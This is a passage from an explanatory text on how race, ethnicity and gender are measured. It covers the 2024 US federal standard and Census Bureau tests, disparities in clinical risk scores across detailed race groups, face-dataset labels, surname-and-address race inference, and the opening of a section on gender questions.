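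The 2024 revision replaced the separate race and ethnicity questions with a single question that has seven categories. It lists "Hispanic or Latino" alongside the five existing races and adds "Middle Eastern or North African", a group previously included in the official definition of White. People may select as many categories as they like, but one is enough, so Hispanic respondents no longer have to choose a race as well. The Office of Management and Budget describes all seven categories as sociopolitical and says they do not define race biologically or genetically.

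Agencies must now also collect data on detailed groups, unless the office agrees that the benefit would not justify the extra work or the risk to privacy. Under "Asian", for instance, the form lists Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, with space for another group. "American Indian or Alaska Native" has no list, so people write in their own answer.

The rule for choosing the listed groups affects who gets a box. An early proposal for the Middle Eastern or North African category listed the two largest Arab nationalities from the Middle East, the two largest from North Africa, and the two largest non-Arab nationalities, which gave Moroccans a box. The final version listed the six largest groups in the 2020 census, so Iraqis gained a box and Moroccans had to write in their answer. The office chose the largest groups because they provide the largest samples. That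 is sensible for national statistics, but a group that is small nationally can be large in one city.

### What the Census Bureau's tests found

The evidence for the new format comes mainly from Census Bureau experiments. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the bureau's 2010 experiment, people were more likely to answer a combined question than a separate question on Hispanic origin. For the 2015 National Content Test, the bureau sent different versions of the questions to a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million homes. It then conducted about 75,000 follow-up interviews to learn how people had understood the questions and preferred to identify.

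Combining the race and ethnicity questions drastically reduced the number of Hispanic respondents who chose "Some Other Race", according to the Office of Management and Budget. This is good evidence that the old format caused many of those answers, because the test compared the formats directly instead of comparing one census with the next. But fewer "other" answers do not by themselves mean that the data contain more information. Someone who used to tick "Hispanic" in one question and "Some Other Race" in the next may now tick only "Hispanic", which fits them better but adds no detail about their race.

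Critics also objected that Afro-Latino people might tick only "Hispanic or Latino" when it appears in the same list as "Black." The 2015 test found no significant difference in the estimated Afro-Latino population between separate and combined questions, and the estimate was slightly higher with a combined question that had detailed checkboxes and write-in fields. In interviews, however, about half of Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined question, although all of them had chosen both Hispanic and Black when researchers recruited them.

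These findings are compatible. In the national test, combining the questions did not noticeably reduce the Afro-Latino estimate, but both formats could miss some of the same people. The researchers chose interviewees who had already given both answers, so the interviews show that the same person can answer differently on another occasion, but not how many Afro-Latino people a national survey would miss. The office accepted the combined question and made further research on this group a priority.

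The 2015 test also compared forms with and without a Middle Eastern or North African option. Many people had asked for that category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. These are the results for people who identified with each group; a person could choose more than one category.

| Group | Without the new option | With the new option |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | White 90.8%, Some Other Race 9.6% | White 79.0%, Middle Eastern or North African 12.6%, Some Other Race 9.3% |
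| Somali | Black 96.2% | Black 94.2%, Some Other Race 4.8%, Middle Eastern or North African 0.0% |
| Sudanese | Black 98.4% | Black 87.2%, Middle Eastern or North African 8.0% |

The office cited these figures when it decided not to name the three groups under the new category. The result is clear for Somalis but less clear for Armenians, one in eight of whom ticked the new box. People may be more likely to choose a category when they see their own group named under it, so more Armenians might have ticked the box if the form had printed "Armenian" beneath it.

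Small changes in wording can also affect how people answer. Experts had recommended adding the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group" to encourage multiple answers. When researchers tested it, the number of people who gave more than one answer fell considerably, and the office removed the sentence. Some experts also feared that in an alphabetical list, where "American Indian or Alaska Native" comes first, people in a hurry would see the word "American" and tick the box to report their nationality. Because this group is small, even a few such errors by people outside it could distort the results. The office let each agency decide the order because there was too little evidence to choose one.

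### When agencies must comply

Starting on 28 March 2024, new federal forms had to follow the revised standard, but agencies had several years to update existing ones. The government has since moved the deadlines twice (Office of Management and Budget, 2025, 2026).

| Date of decision | Deadline for agencies' plans | Deadline for full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 28 September 2025 | 28 March 2029 |
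| September 2025 | 28 March 2026 | 28 September 2029 |
| March 2026 | 28 March 2027 | 28 September 2029 |

The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in the American Community Survey in 2027. In May 2026 it reversed that plan and said it would keep the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). In a filing quoted in Anderson's *The latest FRN on the ACS and PRCS*, the bureau attributed the reversal to the extra year agencies had been given for their plans. This explains little, because the 2024 standard allowed agencies to start before finishing their plans, and the bureau had been testing the question for more than a decade.

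Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee behind the revision, told Talking Points Memo that the decision felt political. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the office's current director, Russ Vought, opposes the standard itself. It argues that diversity programmes and racially drawn voting districts depend on an official scheme for sorting people, and that finer categories generate more grievances. In September 2026 the Census Bureau also proposed, in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), to keep race questions off the decennial census. For now, American Community Survey data will continue to count Middle Eastern and North African people as White by default.

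### Detailed groups in a Boston emergency department

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examines how much broad categories hide in practice, using 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. Patients reported their own race and could choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a narrower one, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers sorted the patients into 4 broad groups and 26 detailed ones, which together cover about 390,000 of the visits.

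Patients who gave only a broad answer accounted for 92% of visits by White patients, 83% by Black patients, 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic patients. The researchers counted these patients as separate detailed groups, so "Asian" with no further detail was one of five Asian groups, alongside Chinese, Indian, Southeast Asian and Korean.

The study considered three outcomes. About 45% of visits ended in hospital admission, and about 6% ended in what the researchers called a critical outcome (transfer to intensive care within 12 hours or death in hospital). Patients came back within 72 hours after about 3% of visits.

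Five risk scores predicted these outcomes. Two were existing clinical scores, the National Early Warning Score and Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage, which add up points for a patient's age and vital signs. The researchers trained the other three, one for each outcome, using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event. These models used 64 variables, including age, sex, symptoms, earlier illnesses and recent hospital visits, but not race.

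Movva and colleagues measured each score's performance in four ways. Two were the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which depend on the threshold above which a score counts as high. The other two summarise performance across all possible thresholds:

AUROC = P(a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it)

AUPRC = average precision across all levels of recall

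AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A score that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks everybody correctly has an AUROC of 1. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate, which is about 0.45 for admission and 0.03 for a return visit. Groups with different outcome rates therefore have different baseline AUPRCs.

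The trained models' performance varied among the detailed groups within every broad group. In 34 of 48 comparisons (three outcomes, four measures and four broad groups), the result for at least one detailed group differed significantly from that of its broad group. The false positive rate differed in all 12 comparisons, and AUROC in 6 of 12. When the models predicted admission, AUPRC was lower for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, but higher for Salvadoran patients. Among Asian patients, Korean and Southeast Asian patients often had unusual results.

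The researchers used the standard deviation to measure how much performance varied across the four broad groups. They then calculated the standard deviation across the detailed groups inside each broad group and averaged the four results. The average spread within broad groups was larger than the spread between them in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. In those nine, an audit that compared only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would have missed the larger source of variation.

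This comparison counts each detailed group equally, regardless of size. The White group contains six detailed groups, but patients who reported only "White" made 92% of its visits. The result therefore shows how much the scores' performance can vary between groups, but gives much less information about how many patients those differences affect. Weighting the groups by size would have made the variation among White patients count for much less.

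### Could small samples explain the result?

Chance inflates the spread between small groups, so Movva and colleagues sampled the broad groups down to the same average size as the detailed groups. The spread within broad groups was still larger in the same nine cases. They also multiplied each p-value by 312 to account for the number of comparisons, which is a strict correction.

Small samples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the check does not rule this out. The 26 groups average about 15,000 visits, but half of them have fewer than 1,600. At the overall rate of 3%, the 774 visits by Korean patients would include only about 23 return visits, so that group's false negative rate for return visits depends on very few people. Matching the average size does not reproduce this much noise. Subtracting the estimated noise from the observed variance, as Lum and colleagues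 did, would be a more direct check.

The confidence intervals for the trained models are probably also too narrow. The researchers randomly split the data 1,000 times, using 30% of patients to train the models and 70% to test them. Because the test sets overlap so much, their results vary less than results from entirely new patients would. For a simple rate, the spread across splits is only about two thirds of the ordinary standard error (√(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.65). With wider intervals, some borderline differences might not be statistically significant. The two existing clinical scores needed no training, and the researchers estimated their uncertainty with the bootstrap instead. These scores showed many of the same disparities, which makes the general finding more convincing.

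### Why the scores worked differently

Movva and colleagues found little support for the common explanation that a model performs poorly for a group because it was trained on too few people from that group. Group size had no significant relationship with any of the four measures for admission or critical outcomes. For return visits, it was related only to AUPRC and the false positive rate.

Outcome rates mattered more and were clearly related to AUPRC and both error rates, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.88, where 1 would mean that the groups came in exactly the same order. For example, the data record Brazilian patients as White, following census guidance, but the hospital admitted them less often than White patients as a whole. The admission model produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for them, and their AUPRC was significantly lower than that of White patients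 for all three outcomes. A table with one row for White patients would hide this, because Brazilians made only 1,466 of about 244,000 visits in that group.

The researchers say the model under-predicted risk for Brazilian patients. However, the same pattern of errors can appear even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose every patient has a true risk of admission of either 60% or 20%, and a hospital flags those above 50%. Half of group P has the higher risk, but only a quarter of group Q does. The false negative rate is then 25% for P and 50% for Q, while the false positive rate is 33% for P and 14% for Q. The hospital misses a larger share of Q's admissions because more of them come from patients with a 20% risk, who are not flagged.

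A better test is calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% have the outcome. The researchers found that at least one detailed group had a significantly different calibration error in 8 of the 12 combinations of broad group and outcome. But their measure averages the absolute errors, so chance errors don't cancel out, and small groups will tend to look worse even if the model works equally well for them. Some detailed groups may have received inaccurate predictions, but this measure probably exaggerates the problem.

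The evidence is stronger that the same information can mean different things for different groups. The researchers compared a model that gave each symptom or earlier illness the same weight for every detailed group with one that let the weights vary by group. For admission and critical outcomes, the second model fitted significantly better in all four broad groups, even after the test allowed for its greater flexibility. Nurses give patients an urgency score on arrival, and its weight was among those that varied. If nurses assigned the score consistently, patients with the same score should have the same risk of a critical outcome regardless of group, but the link between score and risk differed among the detailed groups within three of the four broad groups.

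Patients in different detailed groups also arrived with different illnesses. Records of an underactive thyroid were almost three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients, and records of alcohol abuse were about three and a half times as common among Korean patients. Raising or lowering every prediction for a detailed group by the same amount would not remove all the disparities, because it would not change the order of patients within the group, which determines the group's AUROC and AUPRC.

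People who gave only a broad answer also differed from those who gave a more specific one. Black patients who chose Cape Verdean, African or Caribbean had fewer other illnesses than those who chose only "Black". The researchers suggest that patients who gave a more specific answer were more likely to be immigrants, who are often healthier than people born in the United States. The form did not record why patients gave less detail. Some may have identified with no narrower group, some may not have found theirs listed, and others may not have known they could choose one.

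All of these results come from emergency care at a single Boston hospital. Its Brazilian or Korean patients may differ from those elsewhere, so a particular disparity may not run in the same direction in another city. Still, the results show that a national list can leave out a group that is large locally. Cape Verdeans were the largest specific group among the hospital's Black patients, with 2,677 people, but the federal standard has no box for them. A Boston clinic that used only the federal boxes would depend on Cape Verdean patients to write in their ethnicity.

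### What open-ended questions recover

An open-ended question lets people describe their race or ethnicity in their own words, so it can record groups that nobody thought to list and does not force anyone into a category they reject. When the government invited comments on the standard in 2023, people asked for categories including Caribbean, Mediterranean, Mestizo, Afro-Latino and Trigueño. Others wanted to identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States, but disagreed about whether to use "American Freedman", "American Descendant of Slavery" or another term. An open-ended question can record all these answers without requiring people to agree on a term first.

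Before an analyst can calculate a rate, somebody must still decide whether "Freedman" and "Foundational Black American" belong together, and whether "Armenian" belongs under White or Middle Eastern. In the 2015 test, 79.0% of Armenian respondents ticked "White" even when the new Middle Eastern option was available, while 12.6% chose it. Coding all of them the same way based on the word "Armenian" would have contradicted what one of these groups said about themselves.

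The effect of a coding decision also depends on the sizes of the groups involved. Movva and colleagues note that some people dispute the census guidance that Brazilians are White and not Hispanic. In the Boston data, moving all Brazilian patients to the Hispanic group would remove only 0.6% of White visits, but Brazilians would then make up 4% of Hispanic visits. The move could therefore change the Hispanic figures noticeably while barely affecting the White ones.

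The Office of Management and Budget declined to publish a complete list assigning every nationality to a category, because nationality is only one part of racial and ethnic identity. Without such a list, two agencies can code the same word differently. The office does require agencies to make coded written answers as comparable as possible with answers from forms that have no write-in field, which in practice moves them back towards the fixed categories. For statistical surveys, agencies must also keep a record of their coding procedures and make it available, so that other people can see which choices they made. If agencies kept the original words too, later analysts could code them differently.

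Another weakness of open questions is that people choose how much detail to give. One Korean respondent might write "Korean" and another "Asian", and a count of Koreans would then miss the second. Even with narrower options on the form, 39% of visits by Asian patients in Boston had only the broad answer. A blank space gives people fewer reminders than a list does, so it may well produce more broad answers. It may also lead people with several identities to mention only the first that comes to mind.

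As a compromise, the federal standard places write-in fields next to the boxes, so most people can tick a box while a Moroccan or Cape Verdean respondent can give a specific answer. But ticking a box takes less effort than writing, so the listed groups probably have more complete counts than the unlisted ones. Comparisons between a listed group and a write-in group may therefore involve different amounts of missing data.

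### The case for broad groups

Broad groups make it easier to compare figures over time. In an invented example, 5% of people recorded as White are Middle Eastern or North African and have an unemployment rate of 10%, while the rest have a rate of 4%, so the overall White rate is 4.3%. If a new form gives Middle Eastern and North African people their own category, the White rate falls to 4.0%, although no one's employment has changed. If the Black rate stays at 7%, the gap between the Black and White rates grows from 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points. A reader who didn't know about the new form could mistake this for a real change.

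Broad groups also help agencies enforce civil-rights laws by comparing many employers, schools and other organisations, which they can do only if everyone reports the same categories. A small employer might have two Samoan workers and one Tongan, too few for any useful comparison, but a regulator can combine them with workers elsewhere in the same broad group. This is a good reason to require a common set of broad groups, but organisations can still collect narrower ones, since the Office of Management and Budget requires every detailed group to fit inside one of the seven minimum categories.

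According to the office, small samples are often the main obstacle to publishing figures for specific groups, because they make estimates less precise and respondents easier to identify. Detailed questions also take longer to answer and cost agencies more to process. For these reasons, an agency may collect a detailed answer and still publish only the broad one. Under the standard, agencies that merge categories to reach a minimum sample size should name the merged groups in the label instead of calling them "other".

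Privacy rules could further reduce the detail that reaches the public. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, restricted the bureau's use of noise infusion, methods that protect privacy by slightly altering the data. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warned in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that the restrictions could lead the bureau to publish less data on race and ethnicity. Without such methods, withholding a small group's figures may be the simplest way to protect its members.

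The loss of comparability is the easiest of these objections to address. If an agency asks the same sample of people both the old and new questions, it can estimate how people in each new category would have answered the old one. This method, called bridging, would let an analyst separate a real change in White unemployment from one caused by the change in the form, provided that the sample included enough Middle Eastern and North African people for a reliable estimate.

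## What changes when race is self-reported, judged by others or inferred?

Better answer options help people describe themselves more precisely, but some inequalities depend on how others see them. A police officer deciding whom to stop, for example, usually doesn't know how a person identifies and reacts to how they look. Researchers who study these stops using self-reported race may therefore classify some people differently than the officer did.

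### Four measures for different questions

A person's self-identified race, the race others ascribe to them, their skin tone and their ancestry overlap but can differ. A woman with one Black grandparent may call herself White, while one employer sees her as Black and another as Hispanic. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* warns that a variable that captures only one dimension of race can miss some kinds of inequality. The best measure depends on how the inequality is thought to arise.

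| Question | Most suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do officers, employers or nurses treat people differently on sight? | Ascribed race | They usually don't know how the person identifies |
| Does a service meet the needs of people who consider themselves part of a group? | Self-identified race | Only the person can say whether they belong |
| Do families pass on the effects of past discrimination? | Ancestry | The discrimination may have happened before the person was born |
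| Does a camera work less well for some people? | Skin tone | A camera records the light that skin reflects |

Ancestry here means family history. A genetic test can suggest where someone's ancestors lived, but it can't show whether a bank refused their grandparents a mortgage.

The British police test grouped its volunteers by self-defined ethnicity, which helps to show which communities the errors affect. An engineer would also need to record skin tone and lighting to find out why the software makes those errors. The Gender Shades audit of commercial face-analysis software sorted faces by skin type for this reason.

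Skin tone in surveys is usually an interviewer's judgement, made by comparing a person with a colour chart, so it is less objective than it may seem. The charts also differ. Dermatologists developed the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, while the newer Monk scale has ten shades and is meant to represent a wider range of people. If someone rates a photograph instead, the result also depends on the lighting and the camera.

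The way interviewers rate skin colour can also change over time. *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* compares how Brazilians of similar skin colour identified in 2010 and 2023. The share of dark-skinned people who identified as Black rose from less than half to more than three quarters, and the share of people with medium skin who did so tripled. Light-skinned people also seemed to become twice as likely to identify as Brown, an official Brazilian category, but a simulation suggested that much of this increase came from changes in how interviewers rated light skin.

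### How income gaps depend on the measure

Some of the best evidence on these differences comes from Brazil, where several surveys have recorded the same people's race in more than one way. *Measures of “Race” and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil* (Bailey, Loveman and Muniz, 2012) used a national sample with six measures of race. The same population could be majority White or majority Black, depending on the measure. The racial gap in earnings was larger when interviewers classified people than when people classified themselves.

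The larger gap is not necessarily the more accurate one. If employers judge race much as interviewers do, the interviewers' classification may better capture discrimination at work. But interviewers may notice a person's clothes or home and be more likely to classify a well-off person as White. Income would then affect which race is recorded, and part of the gap would come from how race was measured.

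The number of options also matters. Loveman, Muniz and Bailey (2012) found in *Brazil in black and white* that Brazil would appear both whiter and more unequal if surveys dropped the "Brown" category and made everyone choose between Black and White.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose 50 White people earn 2,000 a month on average, 40 Brown people earn 1,200 and 10 Black people earn 1,000. The Brown and Black groups together average 1,160, which is 840 less than the White group. If the Brown option is then removed, suppose the better-off half of the Brown group, who average 1,500, choose White, and the other half, who average 900, choose Black. The White share rises from 50% to 70%. The White average falls to 1,857, but the average for everyone else falls further, to 933, so the gap grows to 924 even though nobody's income has changed.

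No single measure of race describes inequality best in every country. Bailey and Penner (2014), in *Race, color, and income inequality across the Americas*, compared household income by self-identified race and by perceived skin colour in the United States and 18 Latin American countries. According to UCI News' *UCI-Stanford study finds complex link between income inequality, race*, a gradual scale of skin colour described inequality better in some Latin American countries, while sharper racial divisions described it better in others. A researcher who compares two countries using only one of these measures could therefore conclude that one country is more unequal when the measure just captures its inequality better.

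### People whose recorded race changes

A person's recorded race can also change from one interview to the next. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner examined an American survey that had followed the same people since 1979. Interviewers recorded each person's race at the end of most interviews, and between 1979 and 1998 the race they recorded changed at least once for about 20% of people. People who had become poor or unemployed, or had gone to prison, were afterwards more likely to be recorded as Black and less likely to be recorded as White.

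Some of these changes must be mistakes. An interviewer who ticks the wrong box creates one change, and the next interviewer creates another by correcting it. But random mistakes would not explain why recorded race changed with people's fortunes. If losing a job makes someone more likely to be recorded as Black, a survey that records race afterwards will exaggerate how much more often Black people lose their jobs.

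Yet many people can change their answers without affecting the measured income gap. Muniz and Bailey, in *Does race response shift impact racial inequality*, compared the answers of 400,046 people in Brazil's six largest metropolitan areas who were surveyed twice, nine months apart, between 2002 and 2012. Although 16% reported a different race the second time, the changes did not meaningfully affect estimates of racial income inequality.

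An income gap between groups can stay the same even when people's recorded race changes. If equal numbers of people move from White to Brown and from Brown to White, and both sets of movers have the same average income, neither group's average changes. Low construct reliability is therefore a sign that a gap may be wrong, but it does not show by how much or in which direction.

### Do face datasets agree about race?

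Datasets of face photographs usually record ascribed race, because annotators choose a label by looking at each picture. Developers use these labels to check whether face software works equally well for different groups. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether "Black", "White", "East Asian" and "South Asian" mean the same thing in four such datasets.

For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 80% of the faces so that it would learn the rules the dataset's annotators had followed. They then tested it on the remaining faces and on the other three datasets.

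| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The classifiers agreed on most faces, but all four were less accurate on the other datasets. The drop in accuracy might mean that annotators followed different rules, or only that the datasets contained different kinds of faces. BFW, whose classifier lost the most accuracy, includes photographs of only 800 people.

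To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when classifiers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset generally agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, even though each was trained on a third as many faces. They concluded that the datasets contain conflicting rules.

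The evidence for this is moderate. Average agreement was higher by only 0.02 to 0.07, and the classifiers trained on parts of LAOFIW did not follow the pattern. Photographs in the same dataset may also resemble one another in lighting or style, which could make classifiers trained on them agree more even if every annotator followed the same rules.

Agreement among the four original classifiers also varied by category, averaging 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the disagreements were concentrated on particular people, so occasional bad pictures don't fully explain them.

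Khan and Fu then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each region that the categories are supposed to cover.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

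The datasets seem to define each race by a stereotype that some of its members do not fit. High agreement on "Black" may therefore mean only that the datasets include a narrow range of Black faces. The researchers chose the photographs by hand and had only 27 to 49 per group, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences within each region are large. An audit using these labels could find that software works well for Black people without having tested it on many Ethiopians.

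### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Many organisations have no record of race at all. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask for it except on mortgage applications. Regulators and researchers often estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a person's surname and address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ total

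The method multiplies the share of people with a given surname who belong to a racial group by the share of everyone in that group who lives in the area. It then divides this product by the sum of the products for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

In an invented example, a country has 200 million White people, 40 million Black people and 100 million others. Among people with one woman's surname, 50% are White, 40% are Black and 10% are from other groups. She lives in an area with 2,000 people from each group.

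| | Share of surname | Share of group living in the area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Black | 0.4 | 5 in 100,000 | 2.0 | 74% |
| Other | 0.1 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 7% |

The products are in units of 1 in 100,000 and add up to 2.7, so the probability that she is Black is 2.0 ÷ 2.7, or 74%. Living in an evenly mixed area raises this probability from 40% to 74% because Black people make up a third of the area but less than an eighth of the country. The surname shares already account for the size of each group nationally, so the second term is the share of the group that lives in the area rather than the share of the area that belongs to the group.

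The formula assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues note that this fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another. A longer version of the method also uses first names and makes a similar assumption about them.

### Why two uses of the same probabilities give different gaps

An analyst can use these probabilities to assign each person to a single group, or count each person partly in every group. With the second method, the woman in the example would count as 0.74 of a Black person and 0.19 of a White person, and a group's rate would be

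estimated rate = sum of (probability of belonging × outcome) ÷ sum of (probability of belonging)

Chen and colleagues show that both methods can give the wrong gap, for different reasons. For another invented lender, an analyst knows only where applicants live and the racial make-up of each neighbourhood.

| | Advantaged group approved | Disadvantaged group approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 63 of 70 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
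| Poor neighbourhood | 15 of 30 (50%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Both | 78 of 100 (78%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The true gap is 46 percentage points. If the analyst assigns each person to their most likely group, as in the earlier lending examples, the estimated approval rates are 81% and 29%, a gap of 52 points. This method attributes all the differences between neighbourhoods to race.

If the analyst uses the probabilities, the advantaged group's estimated rate is 0.7 × 81% + 0.3 × 29% = 65.4%, and the other group's is 44.6%. The gap is now only 20.8 points. This method gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same average approval rate, so it ignores the 30-point gap between neighbours. For a large sample, its error for each group is

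error in estimated rate = −(average covariance within areas) ÷ (group's share of the population)

The covariance is positive when members of the group do better than their neighbours. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063 for the advantaged group in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by the group's share of the population, which is half, gives an error of −0.126, the difference between 78% and 65.4%. If neighbours from the two groups had the same approval rates, the weighted method would give the correct gap. If the disadvantaged group did better than its neighbours, the method would overstate its disadvantage.

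Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included self-reported race. They inferred race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for statistics. Assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, because Black and Hispanic applicants in areas where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. Using the probabilities understated the gaps, because most people lived in areas where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

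Analysts often assign people to a group only when their probability of belonging to it is above a threshold, and leave everyone else out. When the researchers raised this threshold from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the gaps were exaggerated even more. The lower threshold was more accurate mainly because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, so it would not necessarily be more accurate elsewhere. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tended to live in more mixed areas, assigning groups could overstate or understate the gap with White applicants, while the weighted method understated it only slightly.

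Chen and colleagues report that BISG was used to support a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company, and that critics objected that the method overestimates disparities. The study's results support that objection when analysts assign each person to a single group, but suggest that weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group could underestimate disparities.

### How inferred race compares with self-reports

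Errors in inferred race can do direct harm when a system uses the guesses to make decisions. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) examines an algorithm that LinkedIn developed to make the top of a candidate list reflect the wider pool. If 20% of the pool is Black, the algorithm is meant to include at least two Black candidates in the first ten.

Researchers measured the error rates of five algorithms that infer race. Four used names and were tested on North Carolina voter records, and one analysed faces and was tested on a set of labelled photographs. The algorithms tended to misclassify people from minorities as White. This often happens when an algorithm assigns each person to the most likely group, because many names are shared across groups and the largest group is often the most likely one for a shared name.

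Ghosh and colleagues then introduced errors at these rates into datasets with known demographics and ran the ranking algorithm. Its results were often much closer to the original unfair ranking than to the best possible fair one. The algorithm counts a White candidate misclassified as Black towards the target for Black candidates, and leaves out a Black candidate misclassified as White. In some cases, the new ranking disadvantaged a group that the original had not. The researchers advise against using inferred demographics in such algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

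LinkedIn's more recent system uses inferred race only to measure disparities. Only about 6% of the company's American members have reported their race in its voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). The system combines these answers with BISG probabilities for other members. It never assigns anyone to a single group, and it encrypts the data so that the team with the race probabilities and the team with the outcomes cannot see each other's individual-level data.

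The researchers also compared three versions of BISG with members' self-reports. Adding first names made little difference. Leaving out addresses slightly improved the match overall but made it worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn uses surnames and addresses.

As an example, the researchers estimated the share of members in senior jobs and compared the results for two groups with those from an earlier analysis that used only self-reports.

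| | LinkedIn's system | Self-reports only |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.3% | 34.6% |
| Black | 21.9% | 33.4% |
| Gap | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |

The two groups are in the same order in both columns, but the shares are about 11 points higher among people who reported their race. Osoba and colleagues attribute this to who was measured, since people who answer a voluntary survey are not typical of all members. The matching order and similar percentage-point gaps are weak evidence that the system works, because two unrelated measurements of two groups would agree on the order half the time by chance, and the gaps come from different populations.

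The system's estimates for all six racial groups fell between 21.1% and 23.3%. The true shares may be that close, but uncertainty about each person's race would also pull the estimates together, because a person whose name and address fit several groups counts towards all of them. The researchers acknowledge this problem. It could also have diluted a real disparity too much to detect in their tests of two of LinkedIn's ranking systems, which found no statistically significant racial disparities. The confidence intervals for those tests allow for sampling error but not for errors in the race estimates.

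### Is an imperfect estimate better than none?

Jacobs and Wallach warn against inferring race or gender because of the consequences as well as the risk of error. A company that guesses people's race creates sensitive information that they chose not to give, and may describe them in a way they reject. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used demographic information that Uber users reported about themselves. They note that critics also worry that such data may encourage small changes to an algorithm when the problem calls for something more radical.

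Osoba and colleagues argue, however, that a company that doesn't measure race cannot find or correct racial bias in its systems. Self-reports also have problems. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) notes that they are often missing from health records, and often not at random. Some recorded answers come from forms with too few options or from other people's judgements. The paper supports using BISG to fill these gaps while better self-reports accumulate. Inferred race may sometimes be the more relevant measure. If an employer rejects applicants after reading only their names, the race that a name suggests may matter more than the race the applicant would report.

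Inferring race is easiest to justify when analysts are looking for disparities across many people, because errors then distort an average, and analysts may be able to estimate by how much. It is hardest to justify when a system uses the inferred race to decide how to treat one person, who may lose an opportunity because of a wrong guess.

Even for averages, the proxy is not enough on its own. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, prove that nobody can assess the fairness of a ranking from proxy labels without making further assumptions. An analyst who knows only that the invented lender approved 81 of 100 people in the rich neighbourhood and 29 of 100 in the poor one cannot tell which group the approved applicants belonged to. The true gap could be anything from 88 points in favour of the advantaged group to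 8 points against it.

A random validation sample of self-reports would narrow this range. It needs to be random because volunteers may differ from everyone else, as LinkedIn's 6% did. If the analyst can't ask people their race, they can at least publish the results of both methods. Results as far apart as 52 and 21 points show readers that the size of the gap depends heavily on how the analyst used the probabilities.

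## What does a two-option gender question miss, and what can a new question get wrong?

American lenders often have to guess people's race, but organisations rarely have to guess gender because nearly every form asks for it. The usual question offers two answers, "male" and "female", and seldom explains what they refer to. This makes no difference for most people, but it matters for transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex registered at their birth, and for non-binary people, who do not identify exclusively as a man or a woman.

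### What "male" and "female" can refer to

A two-option question could be an operationalisation of at least four constructs.

| Construct | Meaning | When it is the relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Sex registered at birth | The sex on a person's original birth record, based on their body | Studying diseases that depend on anatomy |
| Legal sex | The sex that the law recognises, which a person may be able to change | Applying a law that depends on sex |
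| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else | Finding out whether a service works for transgender people |
| Gender expression | How a person presents their gender, for instance through clothes and behaviour | Studying how strangers treat people on sight |

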